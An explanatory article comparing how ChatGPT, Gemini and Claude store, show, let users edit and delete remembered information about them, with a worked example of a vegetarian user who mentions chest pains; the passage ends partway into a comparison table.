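# Visible memory writes and user-editable memory in chat assistants

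## What a chat assistant stores and how it can show it

Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude answer requests with a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it. Since 2024 their makers have been adding memory, which lets an assistant keep information about a user from one conversation and use it in later ones. For example, someone who mentions a diet in March gets suitable recipes in June. How much of this information the user can see varies a good deal. An assistant can announce each thing it stores, list everything on a page that the user can correct, or revise a profile in the background and offer only a switch to turn memory off.

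### Why the model needs stored text

A language model doesn't learn from chatting. Training fixes a large set of numbers inside it, and conversations don't change them. OpenAI tells developers who build on its models that each request is "independent and stateless", so a program has to resend the earlier messages with every new one for the model to follow the conversation. Anthropic gives its developers the same instruction. Both companies can also store the conversation on their own servers, which saves the developer some work, but the model still needs the old messages as input, and OpenAI bills for them again at each turn.

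A new chat starts with an empty transcript. For the assistant to use any information about the user at that point, software outside the model must have stored it as text and must now add it to the prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it answers. For example, when a user opens a new chat and types "suggest dinners", the software finds the line "User is vegetarian" stored for that account and places it before the request, alongside the company's standing instructions. The model processes all of this as one document and suggests a lentil curry.

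Some systems insert the stored text into every conversation. *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025), drawing on an investigation by Johann Rehberger, describes how ChatGPT in the spring of 2025 kept a detailed summary of past conversations and inserted it at the start of each new chat. Other systems fetch text only when it seems relevant, because the context window limits how much a model can take in at once. Gemini 3's window is a million tokens (a token is roughly a piece of a word), and *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) notes that one person's emails and photos often exceed it by orders of magnitude. Google's remedy, "context packing", selects and condenses the pieces that look useful for the request.

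### Entries, old chats and profiles

The simplest thing a chat assistant can store is a saved memory, a short entry about the user kept as a separate item in a list. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives the example "Always give me vegetarian recipes." Adding, changing or deleting an entry is a memory write. In ChatGPT, the model does this during the conversation by calling a tool named "bio". It can do so at the user's request or unasked, and *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that most writes are unasked. According to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, an entry stays until the user deletes it.

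Chat-history reference draws directly on earlier conversations rather than on saved entries. Claude's search of past chats, for example, uses the old transcripts as its store, and each search appears as a visible step in the current chat. ChatGPT's "Reference chat history" setting has a slightly misleading name. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that the system the company introduced behind this setting in April 2025 was an early form of background synthesis.

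Background synthesis is a process outside the conversation that condenses many chats into a changing profile. OpenAI calls its version dreaming. In the company's example, the profile records that the user is going to Singapore in July. After the trip, dreaming automatically updates this to record that the user went there in July 2026. OpenAI lets people inspect the profile through a memory summary, which is a readable overview. Unlike a list of the stored items themselves, the summary only describes what is stored. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, it may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for the summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually, so a user who reads all of it may still not know everything the assistant can use.

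### The life of a remembered fact

An assistant can let users keep a fact out of memory before they type it. One way is a temporary chat, which does not add to memory. Gemini keeps such chats for up to 72 hours, according to Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*, and doesn't personalise from them. Claude also lets users switch memory off for one ordinary chat. Both options require users to anticipate what they will disclose. Claude's switch locks once the first message is sent, when people often don't know what they will say later in the chat. An opt-out control is broader and turns off memory that is on by default, as Gemini's learning from past chats was when Google launched it. Claude never adds chats that take place while memory is off, but ChatGPT may add them later if the user turns memory back on and the chats are still in the history.

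Assistants differ in whether they ask or notify the user when they write to memory. An approval prompt asks for the user's consent before anything is stored. A write notification tells the user at the moment of storage, without asking. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) describes one such notification, a "Memory updated" label with a link to the full list of memories. Silent profile updating stores or revises information with no approval and no notice at the time. For sensitive subjects, Claude combines consent with notification. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude doesn't store topics such as health, religious beliefs or politics by default. The first time it declines to save one, it shows a notice that lets the user turn on storage for the whole category. If the user does, Claude then notifies them each time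 it saves something sensitive.

An assistant can show stored facts in a review panel, a settings page where the user can inspect, correct or delete them. Claude has one, organised by topic. Gemini users began to get one only in November 2026, officially for American adults on a paid plan, according to *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026). A panel could also show the date of each entry and the conversation it came from, which would help a user who doesn't recognise an entry.

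An assistant can also show a stored fact when it affects a reply, using a source display that lists, under the reply, the stored information that contributed to it. ChatGPT's version can name a past chat, a saved memory, a file or an email, and the user can sometimes correct or delete the item from there. OpenAI says its list may leave out some of what shaped a reply, and Google says Gemini's "Your saved info" label sometimes appears by mistake. Gemini users can also regenerate a reply without personalisation, according to Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*. Comparing the two replies gives a rough idea of what difference the stored facts made.

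All three assistants let users correct a memory in plain words in the chat, but these corrections don't always take effect. Venkatachary gives the example of a user who tells Gemini "I don't usually eat steak" and gets another steakhouse recommendation a week later. If an assistant showed the old wording beside the new, the user could at least check that the memory had changed. ChatGPT offers a version history for saved memories on some plans.

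Deletion is the least intuitive part of chat assistant memory. In both ChatGPT and Claude, deleting a conversation does not delete the memories created from it. Deleting a saved memory in ChatGPT also leaves the original remark in the old chat, where ChatGPT can find it again when it references chat history. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a fact fully to go through the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, library files and connected apps. Even then, the company may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. The option "Don't mention this again" makes a fact less likely to come up but does not delete it from its source. Asking "Also delete the two memories from this conversation?" when a user deletes a chat would remove much of this confusion.

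### One message, seven designs

Suppose a user writes, "I'm vegetarian and have had chest pains this week; suggest dinners." The diet is a lasting, useful fact that most people wouldn't mind an assistant knowing. The chest pains are a health matter, possibly urgent and tied to "this week". Whatever its memory design, the assistant should urge the user to get medical help before suggesting dinners. This example assumes that the assistant has no filter for sensitive subjects and uses one memory design at a time, although real products combine several.

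| Design | What it stores | What the user sees | How to undo it | If the user does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write notification | Two entries, "Is vegetarian" and "Has chest pains" | "Memory updated" beside the dinners | Open the notice, delete the second entry | Both entries stay |
| Approval prompt | Nothing yet | Two questions, one for each fact | Answer no | Neither fact enters memory |
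| Review panel | Both entries | Nothing in the chat; two lines on a settings page | Find the page, edit or delete | Both stay and shape later replies |
| Source display | Both entries | Nothing now; weeks later, "chest pains" under an exercise plan | Delete the item from that list | Both stay in use |
| Opt-out control | Both entries | A switch in the settings | Turn off all memory, diet included | Both stay |
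| Temporary chat | Neither fact | A label on the chat | Nothing to undo | The user has to mention the diet again next time |
| Silent profile updating | Some hours later, a profile line: "vegetarian, worried about heart" | Nothing | Delete the chat and hope the next revision drops the line, or turn memory off | The line stays until the process revises it |

The designs differ most in the last column. If a user ignores an approval prompt, nothing is saved, so the assistant suggests a beef stew next week. Nearly every other design stores the information if the user does nothing. A saved entry "Has chest pains" will still be there in the spring, when it is probably false. Synthesis might sensibly change it to "had chest pains in November", but it might also produce "worried about heart", which the user never wrote.

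The wording of the notice also matters. A user can't tell from "Memory updated" alone which of the two facts the assistant saved, and one who assumes it was the diet has no reason to click.

Companies try to treat the two facts differently. Claude would probably save the diet without asking and leave out the chest pains, though the boundary is unclear. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* uses a gluten allergy, remembered for recipes, as its example of a sensitive topic. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless the user asks. It is more guarded on its current help page, which warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it. Google says it aims for Gemini to avoid "proactive assumptions" about health, which limits how Gemini uses a fact but leaves open whether Gemini stores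 it.

The example also shows why visibility and editability need separate treatment. In 2025, Willison got ChatGPT to print its profile of him with a specially worded request. He could read the profile but couldn't delete individual lines, so he could only turn the feature off or archive whole conversations. Before Gemini had its review panel, it offered roughly the opposite combination. Users could delete old chats, and so change what Gemini had to learn from, but they had no convenient way to see what it had learned. The vegetarian in that position could delete the whole dinner conversation, including the recipes, and never find out whether a line about heart trouble had existed.

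### The case for visible writes and the case for silence

The best argument for showing writes is that the user is often the only person who can spot a mistake, and can do so most easily right away. One of the errors Venkatachary lists for Gemini is concluding that a user likes heavy metal from a receipt for concert tickets that were a present for a brother. A notice at the time would let the user fix this quickly. Without one, the mistake affects suggestions for months, and the user sees odd recommendations without knowing why. Showing writes also supports consent, because someone who asks for dinner ideas hasn't obviously agreed to a health record. A prompt, or at least a notice, lets them object before the assistant uses the information. It also spares them the surprise of the assistant later mentioning their chest pains while a colleague is looking at the screen.

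OpenAI makes the opposing case from its experience with saved memories. They depended on strong cues, such as an explicit "remember", so the assistant kept a few facts and forgot the rest. They also went out of date. A user who once asked for a restaurant in Singapore could be back home and still get suggestions for takeaways in Singapore. Background synthesis picks up what people mention in passing and revises it over time, without interrupting them or giving them a list to maintain. One could add that a notice for every small fact would soon train people to dismiss notices, and that a process which keeps rewriting a whole profile may have no distinct moment of storage to announce.

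The two arguments mostly concern different errors. A write notification lets the user catch a memory that is false from the start, like the taste for heavy metal, but not one that becomes false later, because nothing is written when the chest pains stop. Synthesis can correct an outdated memory if the passage of time or a later chat indicates the change, but it will miss a divorce that the user never mentions. A product could also combine the two by revising a profile in the background and showing the changed lines when the user next opens the app.

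Whether the assistant should save something silently also depends on the fact. The case for silence is quite good for the diet, because the risk is low and a question about it would be a nuisance. It is much weaker for the chest pains. Most people rarely send messages of that sort, so a notice takes little of their attention, and a wrong or unwanted entry could do real harm.

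## ChatGPT: from announced entries to a summary written in the background

In 2024, ChatGPT's memory was a list of short entries, and a notice appeared in the chat when the list changed. The version OpenAI introduced in June 2026 is a profile that software rewrites between conversations, with a summary page that users can view. For most of the time in between, ChatGPT had both a list that users could read and a profile that they mostly couldn't.

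### The list of 2024

OpenAI started testing saved memories in February 2024 with a small share of its free and paying users. On 29 April, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, it opened them to everyone on Plus, the $20-a-month plan, except in Europe and Korea. Free users had them by September. Saved memories were on by default, and at launch OpenAI told people to start a new chat and mention whatever they wanted ChatGPT to remember.

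OpenAI added the "Memory updated" notice, which now looks like the defining feature of this stage, after feedback from people in the original test. A user could hover over the notice, click "Manage memories", see every entry, and delete one or all of them. The announcement describes no way to edit an entry's text, so correcting one meant deleting it or telling ChatGPT about the mistake. Entries also didn't link to the conversations they came from. For example, a parent could delete an entry about their toddler loving jellyfish, one of OpenAI's own examples, but would have to search old chats to find the remark that produced it.

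OpenAI has given conflicting accounts of what triggers an entry. In February 2024 it said that users could ask ChatGPT to remember something "or let it pick up details itself". In June 2026 it described the same feature as relying on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember. One of its help pages still defines saved memories as details that users have explicitly asked ChatGPT to keep. Dash and colleagues' finding that most entries are saved without a request fits the 2024 description much better. The conflict matters because someone who believes that only explicit requests create entries has little reason to check the list. In April 2025 OpenAI also updated GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's standard models at the time, "optimizing when it saves memories", but gave no further detail.

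Still, the list had a property that later versions lost. It was everything ChatGPT carried from one chat to the next, apart from the custom instructions that users write themselves. If a fact wasn't on the list, ChatGPT couldn't use it in a new conversation. (Whether the notice appeared at every write is a separate question, which researchers can test with users' data exports.)

Users had to manage the list because its capacity was limited, and an account that reached the limit went into a "memory full" state. In October 2025 OpenAI gave Plus and Pro subscribers automatic management, which keeps some entries "top of mind" and moves others to the background based on how recent they are and how often the user talks about the subject. The same update let people search the list, sort it by date, change an entry's priority and restore earlier versions. These changes made the list easier to inspect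 than ever, but by then it held only part of the information ChatGPT could use.

### The unlisted profile of 2025

On 10 April 2025 OpenAI extended memory to all of a user's past conversations. It described the new material as "insights ChatGPT gathers from past chats". OpenAI first explained publicly that these insights came from an early form of dreaming nearly fourteen months later.

Users could see very little of the profile. The settings had switches for chat history and saved memories, but only saved memories had a management page. OpenAI suggested asking ChatGPT what it had learned from old chats, but Willison needed a specially worded request to get the full text. The profile could also grow larger than the list of saved memories, since OpenAI sets no separate limit on what ChatGPT can draw from chat history.

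The default depended on where the user lived. In most of the world, Plus and Pro accounts with memory on received the feature automatically, and accounts with memory off did not. In the European Union, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, it arrived in May 2025 switched off, and users had to enable it in settings. When a lighter version reached free accounts in June, OpenAI showed Europeans a prompt and again upgraded people elsewhere automatically. The company therefore had a working consent step for background memory but used it only in Europe. It does not explain the difference in its notes.

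ChatGPT showed users where it got its information before it showed them the profile itself. From January 2026, when a Plus or Pro user asked about something from an old conversation, ChatGPT listed any past chat it used as a source the user could open. In May, OpenAI expanded this into a fuller source display on all consumer plans, although only Plus and Pro users might see files and emails there. A user in May 2026 could find out why ChatGPT had recommended a quiet hotel, but still had no page giving an overview of what it had stored.

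### The rewritten profile of 2026

OpenAI released that page on 4 June 2026, along with a new version of dreaming capable enough to replace the list. OpenAI calls the new system "improved memory" and now labels the list "legacy". The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the visible change as a move from bullet points to a prose profile with headings such as work, hobbies and travel. Willison had also used the word "dossier" for the 2025 version. OpenAI started with Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States and planned to add other countries and free accounts over the following weeks. It also doubled memory capacity on paid plans.

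Users can change the summary in more ways than they could the old list. They can type a correction into a box, highlight and correct a single passage, add something new, or give instructions about which subjects ChatGPT should raise and when. Eight days after launch, OpenAI added "Delete and turn off memory", which removes the memories shown in the summary and stops new ones. Because this option does both at once, someone who wants to wipe the profile and start again has to turn memory back on afterwards, and ChatGPT may then build new memories from the chats still in the history.

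When the new system reached a user's account, ChatGPT showed a one-time notice that the method had changed. OpenAI's documents describe no notice for the rewrites that have followed. Users did not have to approve the switch, although OpenAI told them how to go back to the list.

OpenAI leaves improved memory off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in Enterprise workspaces set up for regulated data, and an administrator has to make it available. Even then, the contract that covers patient data under American health privacy law doesn't cover the feature, and OpenAI tells these customers' staff not to enter such data when using it. The restriction exists because of a legal requirement and doesn't show that the system handles health information badly. In ordinary ChatGPT accounts, improved memory is on by default, even when someone is describing symptoms such as chest pains.

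Another ChatGPT feature, Computer History, shows that an assistant can collect information in the background and still let users review it item by item. It was introduced for some Mac users in August 2026 and records selected activity in apps and on websites so that ChatGPT can refer to it later. It is off by default, and people can pause it, choose which apps it covers, and inspect or delete individual items on a timeline. A log of events is easier to show this way than a profile in which every sentence may draw on dozens of chats.

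### OpenAI's reasons and its test results

OpenAI's first reason for replacing the list is that entries go out of date, and its release notes add that saved memories can contradict one another. If a user mentions in March that they're vegetarian and in September that they have started eating fish, a system that mostly adds entries may keep both, and the model then has to guess which is current. A process that reads both chats can work out that the second replaced the first. The list also had to work for hundreds of millions of people over several years, and many of them were never going to tidy it.

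OpenAI says it could offer free users a good enough version only after it cut the computing power needed to serve them to about a fifth. Before that, dreaming worked alongside saved memories and was never sufficient without them.

These are good reasons to revise memory automatically, but OpenAI's announcement gives no reason not to show the user what changed.

To measure the improvement, OpenAI compared memory on the Plus and Pro plans at three points: saved memories alone in 2024, saved memories with the first version of dreaming in 2025, and the new dreaming system in 2026.

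One test measured whether ChatGPT can recall facts about the user. In OpenAI's example, a diver asks what to buy to get automatic flash exposure with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT writes a general shopping checklist. With memory, it names the diver's camera and flashes and recommends a specific trigger that works with one of them. A reply succeeds if it uses the relevant facts correctly. The Decoder reported that the success rate rose from 41.5 percent in 2024 to 67.9 percent in 2025 and 82.8 percent in 2026.

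OpenAI also tested whether replies follow a user's preferences, for instance whether a vegetarian who asks for meal prep help gets vegetarian meals. The score rose from 31.4 percent in 2024 to 71.3 percent in 2026. It was 55.3 percent in 2025, according to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*.

The remaining test used questions whose correct answers depend on how much time has passed. If the stored fact is that a user is planning a birthday party for next Saturday, ChatGPT should stop suggesting caterers after that Saturday. The score rose from 52.2 percent in 2025 to 75.1 percent in 2026. This was the largest gain of that year, as one would expect from a system built to fix stale entries.

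The gains are big enough that the new system is very probably better at using what people tell it. It's harder to say how much better, because OpenAI doesn't state whether the same chat model wrote the replies for all three years. If newer models wrote the later replies, some of the improvement may come from their making better use of the same notes. The 2026 system still failed on about one in six recall questions, one in four time-dependent questions, and slightly more than one in four preference questions. A user who gets one of those failed replies would like to know whether ChatGPT never stored the fact, stored it wrongly, or stored it correctly but didn't use it.

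None of the tests measures whether people know what ChatGPT has stored about them, though such a test wouldn't be hard to design. OpenAI could ask users to write down what they think ChatGPT knows and compare their answers with the profile. It could also put a harmless false sentence into volunteers' profiles and time how long they take to find and fix it. The existing tests can't detect a false line that no question covers. They would presumably also count it as a success if ChatGPT correctly recalled something the user wished it had forgotten.

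### What the summary and the source display leave out

OpenAI says on its current help page that the memory summary may omit some details, including any that are "unsuitable for the summary", but it doesn't define that phrase. It might refer to trivia that would clutter the page, or to sensitive subjects, which a user would most want to check. Users can't tell from the summary which kind has been left out.

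According to the help page, "Delete and turn off memory" deletes the remembered information "shown in the summary". OpenAI doesn't specify what happens to remembered details that the summary never showed.

Users can also ask ChatGPT what it remembers, and the answer may be more detailed than the summary. But the model generates that answer like any other reply, so it can leave things out or get them wrong, and users have no complete list to check it against.

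One of OpenAI's demonstrations shows why people also need the source display. ChatGPT plans a trip to Singapore and favours restaurants that take reservations "because you dislike cramped solo seating". OpenAI describes this imaginary user as preferring a quiet dinner to a crowded bar, which isn't quite the same. The user may have complained about seating in another chat, or the background process may have overgeneralized from a remark about noise. A source that opened the original conversation would show which. If the display leaves that conversation out, the user can't tell where the idea came from.

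Memory also affects ChatGPT's web searches and the ads it shows. ChatGPT can use remembered details to improve a search, for example by adding a diet or a city to a restaurant query. When OpenAI introduced this in April 2025, it noted that searches may go through outside providers, so those providers may receive remembered details. Since February 2026, OpenAI has shown ads to some users on its free and cheapest plans. If a user has ad personalisation on, past chats and memories can influence which ads appear. OpenAI says that advertisers never see the chats or personal details, that users can find out why they got a particular ad, and that during the test it kept ads out of conversations about health and politics.

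Turning memory off stops personalisation, but OpenAI keeps "limited safety and security uses of context in rare, high-risk situations", even for temporary chats. This may be justified, for example if someone hints across several conversations at a plan to hurt themselves. OpenAI doesn't say on the help page which situations qualify, or whether the user finds out afterwards.

Until August 2026, temporary chats neither used memory nor added to it. Users can now choose at the start to let a temporary chat use existing memories, but it still creates no new ones. The default is still to use no memory, and the choice can't be changed once the chat begins. Saving a temporary chat turns it into an ordinary one, so its contents can end up in the profile.

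### Removing one fact

Suppose the user who asked for vegetarian dinners and mentioned chest pains has since learned from a check-up that the cause was a strained muscle, and wants ChatGPT to forget the whole episode. Since the first chat, they have asked about the symptoms twice more, uploaded a letter from the clinic and connected a Gmail account that contains the appointment confirmation.

"Don't mention this again" is the most tempting option, because it sits right there in the summary, but it would leave every copy in place. To remove the fact itself, the user has to go through these places:

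1. **The memory summary.** The user removes any mention of chest pains. OpenAI's deletion instructions tell people to delete the item here, but its list of the summary's controls includes no delete button for a single line. Typing the request into the correction box is probably the way to do it.
2. **Saved memories.** The older list may hold a separate entry, such as "Has chest pains", which survives when the user deletes the chat.
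3. **Regular chats.** The dinner conversation has to go, recipes included, and so do the two later chats about symptoms.
4. **Archived chats.** Archiving takes a conversation out of the main list without deleting it.
5. **Files.** The clinic's letter is in the Library, where ChatGPT automatically keeps uploads. Some accounts now have a replacement called Space.
6. **Connected apps.** The user can disconnect Gmail or delete the email there. Disconnecting doesn't affect old chats in which ChatGPT has already used the email.

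OpenAI's own list ends there, but its other documents suggest two more places to look. Memory can use custom instructions, so a user who once wrote "go easy on exercise, I have chest pains" there has to edit them as well. Locked chats, which OpenAI introduced in October 2026, are easy to miss because they don't appear in the regular history or in search. Locking a chat keeps its new messages from personalising other conversations, but anything ChatGPT remembered before the lock stays in memory. If the user later unlocks the chat permanently, the whole chat can feed into memory again.

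Medical records connected through ChatGPT's Health feature are a further source for users to manage. Since September, new Health connections have followed the user's general settings for connected apps. Under the standard setting, ChatGPT can use the records when they seem relevant without asking each time, though it still asks before sensitive actions such as emailing them to somebody. OpenAI explained that more than 70 percent of Health users had already chosen not to be asked each time. That is a reasonable argument about convenience, but users who do want to be asked now have to find the setting for it.

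The order of these steps probably matters. If the user cleans up the summary first and deletes the chats later, the background process may find the chest pains in the chats and write them back into the summary. Deleting the chats and files first avoids this, although deletions take some time to spread through the system.

Users whose settings still include "Reference chat history" can turn it off, which schedules everything ChatGPT has learned from past chats for deletion within 30 days. Someone who does this to remove a mention of chest pains also loses what ChatGPT learned about their diet. Saved memories and the chats themselves remain, so the user has to delete those separately.

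OpenAI already has some of the features needed for a simpler deletion procedure. Since July 2026 a single search has covered chats, projects, images and documents, and in September the company opened a Privacy Center that gathers links to the relevant settings. Users still have to go to each place and delete each item separately. A button that searched for "chest pains" everywhere, listed the results and offered to delete them together would save most of this work.

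### What a user could check in 2024 and can check now

OpenAI doesn't seem to have changed the memory controls since October 2026. Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes*, which copies OpenAI's announcements, has no entry about them up to 2 December. But ChatGPT can now do more with stored information. In November OpenAI let people save reference images under a name, so someone can store a photo of a dog as "Pepper" and ask for a watercolour of Pepper months later. This works much like the saved memories of 2024, since the user decides what to keep and knows it's there.

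On 2 December OpenAI also opened its "dots" to Plus subscribers. A dot is an agent that keeps working between conversations and can make unprompted suggestions, such as a reminder about preventive care based on connected medical records. A new Activity view helps users follow what the dot is doing, has done and is watching for, but it doesn't list the stored facts behind those actions. If stored information about a user is wrong, an agent might act on it before the user has seen any sign of the error, whereas an assistant that only answers questions would give a bad reply.

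The table compares the saved-memory system of autumn 2024 with improved memory as it stands in December 2026.

| What the user wants to know | Autumn 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Has ChatGPT just stored something? | "Memory updated" appears in the chat | The profile changes later, with no notice at the time |
| What does it know about me? | The full list of entries | A readable summary that may omit details |
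| Is this fact gone? | Yes, if it isn't on the list | A clean summary doesn't settle it |
| Where did this come from? | The entry has no link to a chat | The source display can open the chat, if it lists it |
| Why did I get this reply? | The user guesses from the list | The source display gives part of the answer |
| Is this still true? | The user has to notice and delete it | The process revises it, and the user can correct it |

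The present system is better for someone puzzled by a particular reply, and for someone who would never have tidied a list of memories. It's worse for someone who wants to be sure that ChatGPT doesn't have a certain fact. In 2024 that person could read the whole list, and deleting an entry was enough to keep it out of new chats because ChatGPT couldn't access old chats. Today they can find evidence that ChatGPT has the fact, but there is no page they can check to confirm that it doesn't.

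Where OpenAI offers the choice, users can still restore most of the old arrangement by switching to saved memories in the memory settings and then turning off "Reference chat history". ChatGPT then relies mainly on a list they can read in full, along with their custom instructions and any connected files or apps. Users have to keep that list up to date themselves, and OpenAI's use of the word "legacy" suggests the option may not last.

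## Gemini, Claude and other assistants compared

In 2026, Anthropic replaced Claude's memory summary, which software rewrote every day, with separate topics that users can open and edit. OpenAI was making the opposite change to ChatGPT, replacing its list with a rewritten profile. Google started with instructions that Gemini users saved themselves and has since added information that Gemini gathers from chats and other apps.

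### How Gemini came to learn from old chats

The oldest part of Gemini's memory is a list that the user writes. A signed-in adult can add an entry by clicking "Add" in the settings and typing something like "Remember that I don't own a car", or by saying the same thing in a chat. Each entry has its own edit and delete buttons, and one switch turns off the whole list. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) calls these entries "Instructions for Gemini", although some users still see the old name, "Saved Info". The list is unlikely to surprise users because they asked for every entry.

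Gemini next gained the ability to refer to past chats. *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced* (Citron, 2025) announced on 13 February that subscribers to Google's paid plan could ask about something they had already discussed, or have Gemini summarise an old conversation. Gemini would find the relevant chats and use them in its answer. Users could review and delete their chat history, so they could at least read the material Gemini was drawing on.

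In August 2025 Google had Gemini start learning users' preferences from their past chats. Android Authority's *New Gemini features will give the chatbot a better memory* (2025) noted that people would no longer have to save conversations individually for Gemini to use them. If someone mentions in one chat that they cook for one and in another that money is tight, Gemini may start suggesting cheap single portions, even though they saved nothing. Reading the old chats is then not enough, because the user also needs to know what Gemini concluded from them.

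Gemini's Past Chats personalization was first available to paying subscribers. In February, 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026) reported that free users around the world were getting it. When Google extended it to everyone in Canada, it again turned the setting on by default, according to Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* describes a British launch as well.

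Gemini can also include "relevant insights" from Gmail, Photos and Search history, but only after the user grants access, according to Google's *Make the switch*. Android Authority later reported that Gemini Live, the spoken version, could use past chats and some connected apps too. Users therefore have to opt in before Gemini reads their email for this purpose, but it learns from their chats unless they opt out. Asking first about email is understandable, since an inbox is full of other people's messages, but many people tell a chatbot things they would never put in an email.

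Gemini can also import memories from a competing assistant. The user pastes a prompt supplied by Google into the other assistant, which writes a summary of the user's preferences. The user then pastes that summary into Gemini, which saves the details. This is clumsy, but unlike automatic memory, it lets the user read the whole text before Gemini stores any of it and delete a line such as "has chest pains". Users can instead upload a ZIP file of their entire chat history, but the same remark could then go unnoticed among hundreds of old conversations.

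### What a Gemini user can see and delete

Google's privacy notice lists "chat summaries, and personalized insights" among the content that Gemini generates and Google collects. Gemini's conclusions about a user are therefore data separate from the chats. The notice doesn't mention notifying the user when Gemini produces an insight.

Most users still can't read these insights, because the new review panel is officially limited to paying American adults. They can edit the part of the memory that holds the instructions they wrote themselves.

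According to 9to5Google, users can also ask Gemini "Did you use any info from past chats" after a reply, and Google says that Gemini can show when it used personal context. These checks help someone who already suspects that an odd answer came from an old conversation, but they don't help with an insight that hasn't affected a reply yet or whose effect looks natural.

According to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*, deleting a Gemini chat also deletes anything created in it, such as a document, and the matching record in Gemini Apps Activity, the log of what the user has done in Gemini. Someone who deletes a chat to get rid of one remark may therefore lose work as well. Google warns that a public link to a shared chat remains until the user deletes it separately.

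Google deletes activity automatically after 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit. But if human reviewers have looked at a chat, Google keeps a copy for up to three years, disconnected from the account, even if the user deletes the original. The retention rules in the privacy notice don't mention personalized insights separately, so a user who deletes a chat about chest pains can't tell from the rules when Google will delete an insight based on it.

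Google's legal basis is also hard to follow, because it depends on a distinction few users could draw. For users under EU or UK law, Google relies on consent for its Memory feature, but on its own "legitimate interests" for using past conversations to make an answer more relevant.

### Claude's move from a daily summary to topics

In September 2025, Claude's only memory feature was a visible search of past chats, which it still has. Willison much preferred this to ChatGPT's dossier because he could see exactly when Claude was using old material.

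Anthropic then added background synthesis, in which software condensed the user's chats into a summary every 24 hours. Claude received this summary at the start of each new conversation outside a project (a workspace with its own files and instructions). Glennon, in *Claude Has a Memory. Here’s How to Use It*, told people at Syracuse University that memory had reached all free and paid users in March 2026 and that Claude was building its picture of them "quietly, in the background". Users could read the summary and ask Claude to change it. For a few months, Claude's memory had roughly the design that ChatGPT adopted in June.

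Anthropic has since replaced Claude's old memory summary for all but a small number of organisations. Claude now saves separate topics during a conversation, so if a user mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude has the new date in the next chat. Anthropic let users export the old summary until 9 September 2026 and paste back anything that had gone missing.

Each topic in Claude's memory is a short text file that the user can rewrite or delete. Anthropic's example is a company's old name, which the user corrects once for all later conversations. Anthropic also says the list contains everything Claude remembers, a much stronger promise than OpenAI makes about ChatGPT's summary. This design brings back most of what was good about ChatGPT's 2024 list. The main gap is that Claude can still search old chats on paid plans, so it may find a fact that is missing from the topics.

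The change also made deletion less thorough. Under the daily summary, deleting a conversation removed its contents from memory within 24 hours. Now the topic remains after the user deletes the conversation. There is a plausible technical reason. Software that regularly rebuilds a summary from the remaining chats drops whatever came from a deleted one. Topics persist without being rebuilt, which preserves a user's edits, but the software can then remove a deleted chat's contents only if it has a record of which chat each sentence came from.

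If someone asks Claude for help with a job interview at a competitor and then deletes the chat, a line such as "is interviewing elsewhere" could remain in memory. Claude shares that memory with Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer office tasks, when Cowork runs in the cloud. The user might next ask Cowork to draft an update for their manager, which is one of Anthropic's examples. Claude would probably leave the interview out, but the user would believe that the information no longer exists.

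The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* criticises the new timing for a related reason. Saving during the chat removes the pause at the end, when a user might have decided that the conversation wasn't worth keeping. Few people probably used that pause, but those who did could keep a chat out of the summary by deleting it before the next daily update. Now users can only be sure of keeping a chat out if they decide to before it starts.

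### When Claude notifies the user

Claude notifies users when it saves a memory only if the memory is about a sensitive topic they have allowed it to save. Anthropic documents no such notice for ordinary facts, such as the user's job, projects and the people in their life.

Older versions of Claude's mobile app can't display the notice for sensitive topics, so Claude doesn't save those topics there. If the user later turns the setting off, Claude deletes the sensitive items it has saved. Even if the user asks, Claude doesn't save certain information, including government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history and immigration status.

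The weak point is deciding what counts as sensitive. Anthropic's list ends with the vague phrase "other similar areas" and doesn't mention a secret job search, which for many people would be more damaging than a gluten allergy if it appeared in the wrong place.

Claude offers two ways to keep a conversation out of memory. An incognito chat, Anthropic's name for a temporary chat, stays out of both memory and the chat history. If the user instead turns memory off for a single chat, Claude saves no topics from it, but the chat stays in the history and Claude can find it later in a search. Incognito is the better choice for the job interview. On a company account, though, the account's owner can still access incognito chats through data exports.

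In the daily-summary version of Claude's memory, each project had its own separate memory. Claude can now also use what it learned in a project in chats outside that project, unless the user turns off "Use account memory" for the project. A consultant who set up one project per client last year might not realise this.

In most company accounts created since 31 October 2026, memory is on by default for each member, while in older ones members have to turn it on themselves. Owners can switch memory off for the whole organisation but can't read anyone's entries. Switching it off used to delete every member's memory immediately. Anthropic now keeps the entries, and members can't view or delete them until an owner turns memory back on. Under the old rule, members could lose memory they found useful, but it was better for anyone who wanted the information gone.

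### The three assistants side by side

The table covers personal accounts.

| Assistant | Default | Notice at the write | What the user can see | Direct editing | Source display | Temporary chat | What deleting a chat removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, December 2026 | On | None documented for profile rewrites | A summary that may omit details | Yes, through corrections to the summary | Yes, but may be incomplete | Yes; can use memory if the user chooses | The chat; memories from it stay |
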